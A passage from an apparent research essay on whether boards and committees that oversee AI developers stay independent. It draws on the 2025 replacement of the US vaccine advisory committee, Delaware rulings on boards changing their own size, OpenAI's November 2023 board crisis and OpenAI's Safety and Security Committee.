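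- **Hepatitis B:** The committee had long recommended a dose for all newborns. In December 2025 the new members voted 8–3 to leave the decision to parents when the mother tests negative for the virus.

The new members did not vote as a bloc. In September they split 6–6 on whether states should require a prescription for COVID-19 vaccines, and the chair broke the tie against the requirement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC panel votes to change MMRV, COVID-19 vaccine guidance*. They also postponed the hepatitis B vote that month because most members wanted more data, as CIDRAP's *ACIP tables vote to delay hepatitis B vaccine birth dose* reported.

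The removals made these results much easier to reach. If the 17 former members had also voted on hepatitis B, the proposal would have needed 15 of 28 votes, so at least seven of the former members would have had to support it.

But replacing the committee's members was only one cause of the change in US vaccine policy. In May 2025, before dismissing any of them, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. The government bypassed the committee both times, even though Kennedy had chosen all of its members by January.

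### The court's ruling on the new committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise the US government to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work to be done. In March 2026 Murphy found that the new vaccine committee probably broke this rule. Of its 15 members, "only six appear to have any meaningful experience in vaccines", though the committee's charter called for such expertise. The government replied that all the members held advanced degrees and had a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

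The selection process also weakened the government's case. Filling seats had historically taken about two years, with a broad call for candidates and an in-depth review of applicants. Kennedy's first round took less than four months, even on the most generous reading. Murphy suspended 13 appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January cut to childhood vaccinations. He did not reinstate the former members. He also refused to suspend only enough appointees to restore balance, because the court would then in effect have chosen the committee's members by veto.

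The ruling is preliminary, and the government appealed only the part about appointments. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the chief judge of the appeals court said at a hearing in October 2026 that the order did not explain what authorised or justified blocking the appointees. A government lawyer argued that the order had stopped the committee from meeting at all.

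Because of that stoppage, private insurers don't have to cover a new Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA approved in August 2026, since it has no recommendation. Kennedy has not seated replacements, though the CDC has opened nominations, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Suspending a badly chosen body can therefore protect the body's earlier decisions but leave new questions unanswered.

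### Why cause is hard to establish

People with the power to appoint members usually choose people they expect to agree with. If a new member then votes their way, the member may already have held that opinion, may feel loyal to the appointer, or may fear losing the seat. The voting record is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Protection from removal would reduce the fear but would not stop a company from choosing people who already agree with it.

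Whatever changes a body's membership often affects its decisions in other ways too. A new health secretary brings new policies as well as new advisers. A new chief executive may hire different safety staff, set different thresholds and appoint different reviewers in the same year. The questions put to the body may also change. The vaccine committee voted on thimerosal at its first meeting after its members were replaced, so the old and new committees' votes differ partly because they were on different questions.

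Random assignment would solve much of this problem, because the people under review could not pick sympathetic reviewers. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India, covered in a later section, used random assignment. Companies are unlikely to appoint directors at random for a study, so researchers studying boards have to rely on outside events, such as the 2002 listing rules, or on comparisons between directors voting on the same proposal.

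### How far the results apply to AI safety committees

The evidence on boards and medical panels supports a modest expectation that members chosen by the people they oversee will, on average, be easier on them. It does not show how large the effect would be in an AI company, and some of the measures don't work well there. For example, members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve terms of only a year. Once a chief executive has been in office that long, the current leadership will have appointed or reappointed every member, so the co-opted share will be the same whether the group is strict or lenient.

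The drug committee results may be more useful for judging outside evaluators, because they suggest checking whether an evaluator depends on one developer or works for several. An evaluator with several clients might be less partial to any one of them. But drug companies compete for approval of particular products, while AI developers may share an interest in lenient evaluations, so ties to several developers could be less reassuring than ties to several drug companies.

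Having few votes to compare also makes the effect of a membership change hard to detect. Suppose a change of members raised the share of votes for release from 50% to 60%, about the size of the effect that Pham-Kanter found for ties to a single company. A researcher would need nearly 400 votes from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A nine-member committee that voted on ten releases a year would take more than four years to produce each set. The researcher would need even more votes because members influence one another. A complete reversal of the committee's position would be detectable much sooner, as it was with the vaccine committee.

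Safety committees' decisions are also harder to judge. Coles and colleagues could compare dismissals with share returns, but a model that causes no visible harm may still have been unsafe to release. Researchers would need each member's vote, the test results available at the time, the dates of and reasons for every appointment and departure, and the cases that executives withdrew or never submitted. AI companies publish very little of this. The Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't cover a private company's own panel, so outsiders could not use its balance rule to challenge the appointments in court.

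## What courts have ruled when a board changed its own size

Outsiders can rarely challenge a private company's appointments in court, but its shareholders sometimes can. The main rulings come from Delaware, whose law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm. They concern boards that changed their own size, or the balance of votes among shareholders, during a fight over who should run the company.

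Delaware courts normally defer to directors under the business judgment rule, which presumes that they acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. The state's Supreme Court limited that deference in 1971, after the board of Chris-Craft Industries moved its annual meeting to an earlier date and a more remote place to hinder shareholders who wanted to replace the directors. The board had broken no rule, but the court restored the original date because "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible", as Seitz (2023) recounts in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.*

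### Blasius v. Atlas

At the end of 1987, the US company Atlas Corporation had seven directors, though its charter allowed up to fifteen. Its largest shareholder, Blasius Industries, owned 9.1% of the shares and wanted Atlas to borrow heavily, sell assets and pay the proceeds to shareholders. On 30 December, Blasius proposed enlarging the board to fifteen and electing eight directors of its choosing. The proposal would take effect if holders of a majority of the shares agreed in writing.

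Blasius proposed adding eight directors to Atlas's board of seven, enough to outvote the existing members. The next day the board met by telephone, enlarged itself to nine and filled both new seats. Only six seats then remained under the cap of fifteen, so even if Blasius won them all, its directors could still be outvoted nine to six. Atlas's directors also served staggered terms, which end in different years, and one of the two the board had added held a seat until 1990.

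Both new directors were well qualified. One was an expert in mining economics who had discussed a seat with the chief executive in 1986, and the other was the company's chief financial officer. The existing directors argued that they were carrying out an earlier plan to strengthen the board. In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, the judge, Allen (1988), agreed that the appointments were sensible but found that their main purpose was to stop shareholders from electing a new majority. The chief executive had not pursued the idea for about a year until Blasius appeared. The company's lawyer didn't want to wait for the board meeting already planned for 6 January because he feared that a court might forbid the expansion first. The chief executive testified that, in the short term, the appointments did prevent Blasius from electing a majority.

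Allen nevertheless found that the directors had acted in good faith. They feared that Blasius's plan would badly damage the company, and he considered that fear reasonable. Atlas's investment bank reported a week later that the plan could end in bankruptcy, and Allen himself was inclined to think the plan unsound.

Allen still struck the expansion down, because the dispute was about who had the authority to choose the board. Directors are the shareholders' agents, so a court cannot let them decide whether shareholders may replace them, however honest and competent they are. The board was free to spend company money on persuading shareholders to reject the plan. Allen did not ban all such interference, since a board might, for example, need to protect small shareholders from a coercive takeover. But a board that acts mainly to frustrate a shareholder vote must show a "compelling justification"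 beyond its belief that it knows better than the shareholders.

Blasius still lost, because each of its proposals had fallen about 45,000 shares (1.5% of all the shares) short of a majority, and Allen upheld that result in the same opinion. Expanding the board was unlawful, but it turned out not to decide who controlled Atlas.

### MM Companies v. Liquid Audio

Liquid Audio, which provided software and services for distributing music online, had five directors with staggered terms. MM Companies belonged to a group that held just over 7% of the shares and had been trying to gain control of the company for more than a year. It nominated candidates for the two seats due for election in September 2002. It also asked shareholders to create four more seats and fill them with its nominees.

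By mid-August it was clear that MM would win the first two seats. The board then expanded from five seats to seven and chose the two new directors. The table shows how many seats MM would have held in each case.

| Outcome | With the original five seats | With seven seats |
|---|---|---|
| MM wins two seats | 2 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| MM wins two seats and one other director resigns | 2 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
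| MM wins two seats and two other directors resign | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| MM wins two seats and the four extra seats | 6 of 9 | 6 of 11 |

The expansion would not have defeated MM's full proposal, because six votes are still a majority on a board of eleven. The directors worried that two of them might resign rather than serve with MM's nominees, which would have given MM control of the original board and endangered a merger that the directors favoured. Shareholders elected MM's two nominees and rejected the four extra seats.

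The trial court upheld the expansion, reasoning that shareholders had the same choices after it as before. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc* (Holland, 2003). The trial court had found that the board's main purpose was to reduce the influence of MM's nominees, and the Supreme Court held that this purpose alone was enough to require a compelling justification. That requirement applied even though MM had won its two seats, and regardless of whether a challenger wanted outright control. The court struck down the expansion even though the directors had said that the company would benefit from two more outside directors.

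The court treated dilution as a harm in itself. MM kept both of its seats, but its share of the votes fell from 40% to 29%. Holland faulted the board for adding and filling seats just before a contested election to weaken the result, but did not question a board's general power to add seats and fill them.

A board can also break these rules by shrinking. In *Pell v. Kill* (2016), which Seitz summarises, a board facing a contested election cut the number of seats up for election from three to one, which guaranteed the sitting directors a majority of three to two. The board said a smaller board would be cheaper and more efficient, but the court did not accept this and blocked the change.

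### How Coster v. UIP restated the test

Courts found the demand for a "compelling justification" hard to apply. Once a judge required one, the board almost always lost, so judges who thought a board had behaved reasonably tended to find that its main purpose lay elsewhere. In *Coster*, the Delaware Supreme Court replaced this with a test in two steps. The board has to prove both:

1. It faced a real threat to an important interest of the company, and its motives were proper, not selfish or disloyal. The claim that the board knows what is best for shareholders does not count as a threat.
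2. Its response was reasonable in relation to the threat and went no further than necessary. The response must not deprive shareholders of a vote or coerce them into voting a particular way.

The case itself concerned a sale of shares. Steven Schwat, a founder, and Marion Coster, the widow of another founder, each owned half of UIP Companies, a property services business in Washington, D.C. They could not agree on electing directors, so Schwat and two executives stayed on the board. Coster asked a court to appoint a custodian with full control over the company. The board then sold a one-third stake to Peter Bonnell, a long-serving executive and director. The sale cut Coster's stake from a half to a third, ended her power to block decisions and removed the deadlock behind her request for a custodian.

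The court upheld the sale in 2023. The lower court had found that appointing a custodian with such broad powers would have let UIP's business partners end contracts its revenue depended on, a threat it called an "existential crisis". UIP had promised Bonnell shares long before the dispute, and Coster's late husband had favoured a similar succession plan. The sale made Coster, Schwat and Bonnell equal owners, so Coster could still outvote Schwat by siding with Bonnell, who had disagreed with Schwat before. The board could instead have given Schwat outright control by issuing him an extra share.

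The lower court found that the board had also wanted to weaken Coster's bargaining position, and said the case involved many close calls. *Coster* therefore gives a board more freedom to act than *Blasius* seemed to, if the board can point to a specific danger and a limited response.

Timing matters a great deal under all these rulings. Seitz remarks that the circumstances would have been different if the Atlas board had added its two seats "on a clear day", before any challenge. An AI developer's decision to fill its board with friendly directors would be much harder to challenge in court if it were made while nobody was contesting an election than if it were made the week before a vote.

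### Why committees have less protection

These cases protect the votes of shareholders, who do not normally elect the members of a safety committee. If a board adds three friendly directors to its safety committee the day before a decision on a release, it dilutes the other members' votes, much as Liquid Audio's board diluted the votes of MM's nominees, but it does not interfere with an election. A shareholder could still argue that the directors acted disloyally, but the stricter test applies only to board elections and to votes in contests for control.

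The table compares the default rules for boards and their committees. Most of the rules come from the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, but the rule on board vacancies is in a separate part of the Code.

| Question | Board of directors | Board committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the size? | The bylaws set it or say how to set it, unless the charter fixes a number | Usually the board, with a minimum of one director |
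| Who fills empty or new seats? | A majority of the directors in office, unless the charter or bylaws say otherwise | Usually the board |
| Who can remove a member? | Holders of a majority of the voting shares | Usually the board |
| How many members make a quorum? | A majority of the total number, which the company can lower to a third | A majority of those then serving, which the company can lower to a third |

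The code lets a board give a committee most of its own powers. It sets no fixed term for committee members and lists no grounds that a board must show before replacing one. Unless the charter, the bylaws or an outside agreement provides otherwise, a board can usually create, refill or dissolve a committee by resolution. A director who opposes a release may therefore lose a committee seat but stay on the board. The conditions that state attorneys general set for OpenAI give its safety committee some extra protection.

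Removals also lower a committee's quorum. If the board removes two of five members and leaves their seats empty, two members are enough to make a decision. Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, so these rules don't cover a panel of outside experts or a management group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

Members of the full board are safer from removal. Shareholders can normally remove directors without giving a reason, but if the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter says otherwise. If one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. By default, the remaining directors elected by that class fill any vacancies among its seats. Anthropic's trust holds such a class of shares, so it has voting rights that a court could protect.

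The default rule on vacancies gives a lot of power to whoever stays after a wave of resignations, because even a sole remaining director can fill the empty seats. As a check, shareholders with at least 10% of the voting shares can ask a court to order an election if the directors in office make up less than half of the full board.

A charter can also give some directors more votes than others, which changes the balance of votes without changing the membership. The extra votes carry over to committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. On a committee of five, a director with three votes and an ally with one would together have a majority, with four of the seven votes.

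### Who can sue over a company's public purpose

A public benefit corporation's board must balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. A board that weakened a safety committee to speed up releases could arguably breach this duty. But the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* says that directors owe no duty to members of the public because of their interest in that benefit, so a person whom an unsafe model might harm could not sue on this ground.

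Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At a company worth $100 billion, shareholders would need $2 billion in shares before listing and $2 million afterwards. These limits apply only to suits over that duty, so they would not stop a smaller shareholder from challenging interference with an election.

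Winning would still be difficult. The law treats directors as having done their duty to shareholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that replaced a cautious committee member after hearing reasonable arguments for it would probably meet that standard.

### Changes to Delaware law in 2025 and 2026

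In March 2025 Delaware passed a law, SB 21, that made it harder to challenge transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. Many people saw it as an effort to keep companies that were considering leaving the state, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

If the board of a listed company decides that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts must now presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction the director is not a party to. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption, and nomination by someone with a stake in the transaction is not enough by itself. Given what Coles and colleagues found about co-opted directors, the presumption may protect some directors who are independent only on paper.

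The amended Delaware Code's safe harbour for conflicted transactions probably has little direct effect on safety decisions. It covers transactions such as a contract between an AI developer and a company in which one of the developer's directors has a financial interest. Releasing a model is not usually such a transaction, and a gain that a director shares with all the other shareholders does not count as a conflict. The Code also expressly preserves courts' power to block devices intended to prevent "a change in the composition of the board of directors", so *Blasius* and the later rulings remain in place.

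The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new rules on conflicts in February 2026, including their application to earlier transactions. Further amendments took effect in August 2026, but they changed three other sections of the law and did not affect director independence (Richards, Layton & Finger, *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law*, 2026).

SB 21 also narrowed the range of records that shareholders can inspect before they sue, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Revamps Its General Corporation Law* (2025) explains. Shareholders can still inspect board committee minutes, the materials those committees received and directors' independence questionnaires. To get most other records, a shareholder must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

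This could make it harder to find evidence of motive. In *Blasius*, the evidence included a diary entry in which Atlas's chief executive wrote, two months before the expansion, that "we must dilute these people down" by issuing shares. The list doesn't include private diaries or the minutes of a management safety group, though a shareholder who has filed a suit can still seek both through the court.

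## The replacement of OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The Delaware rulings in *Blasius* and *Liquid Audio* would have been little help to these directors, because those rulings protect shareholders' votes, and the directors of the non-profit that then controlled OpenAI answered to no shareholders. They filled vacancies on the board themselves.

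Many details became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. He also wanted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lose their board seats, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that in May 2026 an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not consider the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The witnesses testified under oath, but no court decided whose account of November 2023 was right.

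### How the board shrank to six

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* divides the remaining six into two equal groups:

- **Employees:** Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.
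- **Independent directors:** Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

According to press reports at the time, the directors disagreed for months about who should fill the vacancies. The seats were still empty when the board voted to remove Altman.

The smaller board made Altman's dismissal possible. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever told lawyers for Musk and OpenAI in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and several directors then left in quick succession, for different reasons. Nobody seems to have shrunk the board for this purpose. Vacancies often help the executives under review,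 but these helped the directors who wanted to remove Altman.

### The complaints about Altman

In a short public explanation on 17 November, OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

In a May 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman did not tell it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former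 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her account supports Toner's, though Zilis still works for Neuralink and has four children with Musk.

Sutskever set out his own complaints in a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to those directors because he thought Altman would find a way to end their discussions if Altman learned of them.

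The memo was weak as evidence in two ways: most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". When he testified, Sutskever had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Those interests would give him a reason to protect OpenAI, so they don't explain why he confirmed his criticisms of Altman.

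Altman denied the central charge, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reported.

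### The Deployment Safety Board

Some of the complaints concerned a different review body, the joint Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Witnesses at the trial described two occasions when someone allegedly bypassed it or tried to.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she said that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. The article describes the release in India as one of the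 red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman. If Campbell's account is right, Microsoft, one of the two companies the safety board served, bypassed the board without changing its membership.

The second allegation concerns Altman himself. Murati testified that he had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's memo, relying on Murati, described a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. Murati's testimony is evidence that Altman misinformed her about the need for a review, but it does not establish that the model avoided one.

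### The attempt to remove Helen Toner

In October 2023 Toner and colleagues published a research paper that contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Altman then tried to have her removed from the board, according to a Bloomberg report that OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* summarises.

Sutskever had an ordinary reason to object to the paper. He remembered it as praising Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and thought that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed Toner's possible departure from the board with Altman and supported it at least once, but a few weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

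Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three of the six votes. If removing a director took more than half of the full board, they also needed D'Angelo or McCauley. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports an allegation from the trial that Altman lied to another director about McCauley's intentions towards Toner. The allegation matters because a director who believed that McCauley wanted Toner to leave might have concluded that there were already enough votes to remove Toner and that resisting was pointless.

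### The vote to dismiss Altman

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner formed the board majority that fired Altman. Gizmodo reported that Toner later said "all four of us who fired him" had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them. The four also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay at the company.

The table shows how the same vote would have gone with different members, assuming that a dismissal needed a majority of the directors in office and that "allies" would have voted to keep Altman.

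| Change before the vote | Votes to dismiss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | Dismissed |
| Toner leaves and her seat stays empty | 3 of 5 | Dismissed |
| An ally replaces Toner | 3 of 6 | Stays |
| Toner and another of the four leave | 2 of 4 | Stays |
| One ally joins the board | 4 of 7 | Dismissed |
| Two allies join the board | 4 of 8 | Stays |
| Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd stay and all back Altman | 4 of 9 | Stays |
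| Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd stay and one votes to dismiss him | 5 of 9 | Dismissed |

Removing Toner would have saved Altman only if an ally had taken her seat. To appoint one, Altman and Brockman would have needed the vote of one of the other three directors, and the board had already spent months failing to agree on new members. Filling two vacancies with allies would also have been enough to keep Altman in office, so the stalemate over vacancies mattered at least as much as the dispute over the paper.

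The count may still understate Toner's importance. She testified that the process started when Sutskever approached her with his concerns, according to WSOC-TV's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. If she had already left, he might have gone to D'Angelo or McCauley instead, or he might have kept his concerns to himself. Sutskever's vote was as decisive as hers, because the board would have split three to three if he had voted the other way.

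### Five days of pressure

Brockman resigned from the company in protest on the day of the dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, soon tried to rehire Altman. On the night of Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft, according to a timeline by Read Max.

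Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees then signed a letter calling for the directors to resign and for Altman to return, Good Morning America reported. More than 90% threatened to quit. They were loyal to Altman, and many also had money at stake because they held shares in a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion. TIME describes a pressure campaign by these employees, Microsoft and venture capital firms.

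Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, but this did not give Altman a majority. With Altman and Brockman off the board, four directors remained, and the other three could outvote Sutskever. They could have kept Altman out for as long as they were willing to accept the consequences.

The directors and OpenAI's executives discussed those consequences at a meeting. According to Sutskever, the executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her point had some basis in OpenAI's structure, since the non-profit's mission was to benefit humanity and did not require the company to survive. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were "definitely" not them.

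The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that it failed because of practical obstacles. Toner disputes this. According to Marketing AI Institute, she says that she did not bring about the call with Anthropic and that the other directors did not support a merger.

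The directors had little support even from people who shared their concerns, such as Murati. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and she later testified that he had sometimes deceived her and others. She still wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the board to justify his dismissal more fully. She said the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

### The new board

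On 21 November the directors agreed to reinstate Altman, and all of them except D'Angelo agreed to leave. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also joined. At the end of the month, OpenAI announced that Microsoft could send a non-voting observer. The board had six members before the dismissal, four after it, and three after the agreement.

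Accounts of who chose the new directors differ in emphasis. Taylor and Summers wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about conditions for his return that included removing the old directors and vetting new ones with Nadella's approval. Both accounts could be accurate, because directors can formally appoint successors whom someone else proposed or approved.

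The new board appeared more independent, since employees had held three of the six seats before the dismissal and held none immediately after the replacement. In March 2024 the board added three outside directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. Altman also regained his seat, bringing the board to seven members. All the outside directors except D'Angelo had joined after Altman became chief executive, so Coles and colleagues would count them as co-opted, though that does not prove that they favoured him.

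Employees and investors forced the old board to reverse its decision before the new directors took over, so the change of members did not cause the reversal. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the old board had agreed both to resign and to restore Altman. The new board later endorsed the reversal. Its membership may have affected what OpenAI did next, including its creation of a safety committee in 2024, but there are no comparable votes from before and after November 2023 to show how.

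### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee made up of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024:

- **Cause:** The dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. The directors were not acting on worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
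- **Explanation:** The board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- **Process:** The directors acted on a shortened timetable. They did not warn important stakeholders, carry out a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond.
- **Authority:** The board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not require it to do so.

Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

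The summary supports the directors' account of their reasons but leaves open whether Altman had in fact been less than candid. Its criticism of the process is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review" that the board had announced. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. Taylor and Summers, the two directors who commissioned the investigation, had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, so a finding that the dismissal was justified would have put them in a difficult position. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

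Toner and McCauley answered in *The Economist* in May 2024, standing by their decision, as Business Insider reported. They wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and of internal safety protocols. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims, and cited the review.

The two sides disagree less about safety than this exchange suggests. According to Fortune (2024), Toner herself has denied that a frightening technical advance led to the dismissal. Shear wrote when he took over that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". The directors were therefore not trying to stop a particular model. But directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them will have trouble judging whether the company's safety procedures work. The review found that no safety concern had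 prompted the dismissal, but that finding does not show whether the board was getting the information it needed to oversee safety.

### Retaliation or a badly handled dismissal

On one reading, the directors lost their seats for using the power OpenAI had given them. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the non-profit board was now subordinate to Altman, and that Altman was subordinate to the financial interests that had restored him. The reported attempt to remove Toner fits this reading, since it followed her criticism of the company and came before the board dismissed Altman.

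Other critics blamed the directors. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected that four people had so much control over a powerful company and had explained their decision only vaguely. Sutskever's unverified memo, Murati's unanswered request for reasons and the lack of a hearing for Altman all support this criticism. A chief executive treated this way by the board could fairly ask for different directors.

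Poor preparation helps explain why almost nobody inside OpenAI defended the board, and why the board could not sustain its decision to dismiss Sam Altman. It does not fully explain why the directors had to leave, because they could have corrected an unfair dismissal by reinstating Altman and holding a proper inquiry. But nearly all the staff had lost confidence in the directors, so they might have had to resign even if Altman had asked for nothing.

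The new board's endorsement of Altman's return is weak evidence that the board was captured. A fully independent board might also have endorsed his return after seeing how close the company had come to collapse.

### What formal power is worth when staff and capital can leave

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale agreed that they had acted within it. They gave way because OpenAI depended on people and money they did not control, not because anyone outvoted them or persuaded a court to remove them. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have kept their authority over OpenAI, but the same researchers could have built similar systems at a company where the non-profit had no say. A director who cared only about safety might have compromised for that reason.

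The employees' threat to leave worked because they could leave together. One researcher who resigned in protest would have lost a job and changed little. A letter signed by nearly all of them, combined with Microsoft's offer, made leaving less risky for each person and much more damaging to the company. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, by contrast, each director keeps quiet for fear of being in a losing minority.

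The pressure might have been weaker if the board had prepared better. Sutskever seriously misjudged employees, expecting them not to "feel strongly either way". The directors could have secured Murati's support before appointing her, verified the memo's main claims and given staff examples of what Altman had done. Some of these steps were risky, because wider consultation might have alerted Altman to the plan while he still had a vote, and he would have needed only one of the four directors against him to change sides.

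Dismissing a popular chief executive is also one of the most disruptive decisions a board can make. Delaying a model by a month would harm employees and investors far less, and few people would be likely to resign over it. A body that can stop a single release may therefore find that power easier to use than OpenAI's directors found theirs in 2023. Management would still have to carry out the body's decision, and if the chief executive refused, the directors would again have to consider dismissing someone even though many staff might leave too.

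## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal and return. The board soon changed the committee's members and gave it more power, and in 2025 two state attorneys general made OpenAI promise to preserve much of that power. The counts in the table assume that nobody left the committee without an announcement.

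| Date | Change | Members | OpenAI managers and staff | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The board creates the committee | 9 | 6 | Can only make recommendations |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | 10 | 6 | Same |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | 11 | 6 | Same |
| September 2024 | Altman, Bret Taylor and five staff leave | 4 | 0 | Can delay a release |
| October 2025 | OpenAI makes its agreements with the attorneys general | 4 | 0 | Can halt a release, under terms agreed with the states |
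| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | 5 | 0 | Same |

### From advising to delaying releases

OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead the first committee: board chair Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five OpenAI executives held the other seats, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024). Altman and the five executives who worked for him could therefore have outvoted the three outside directors six to three. The committee had 90 days to produce its first recommendations, which went to the full board.

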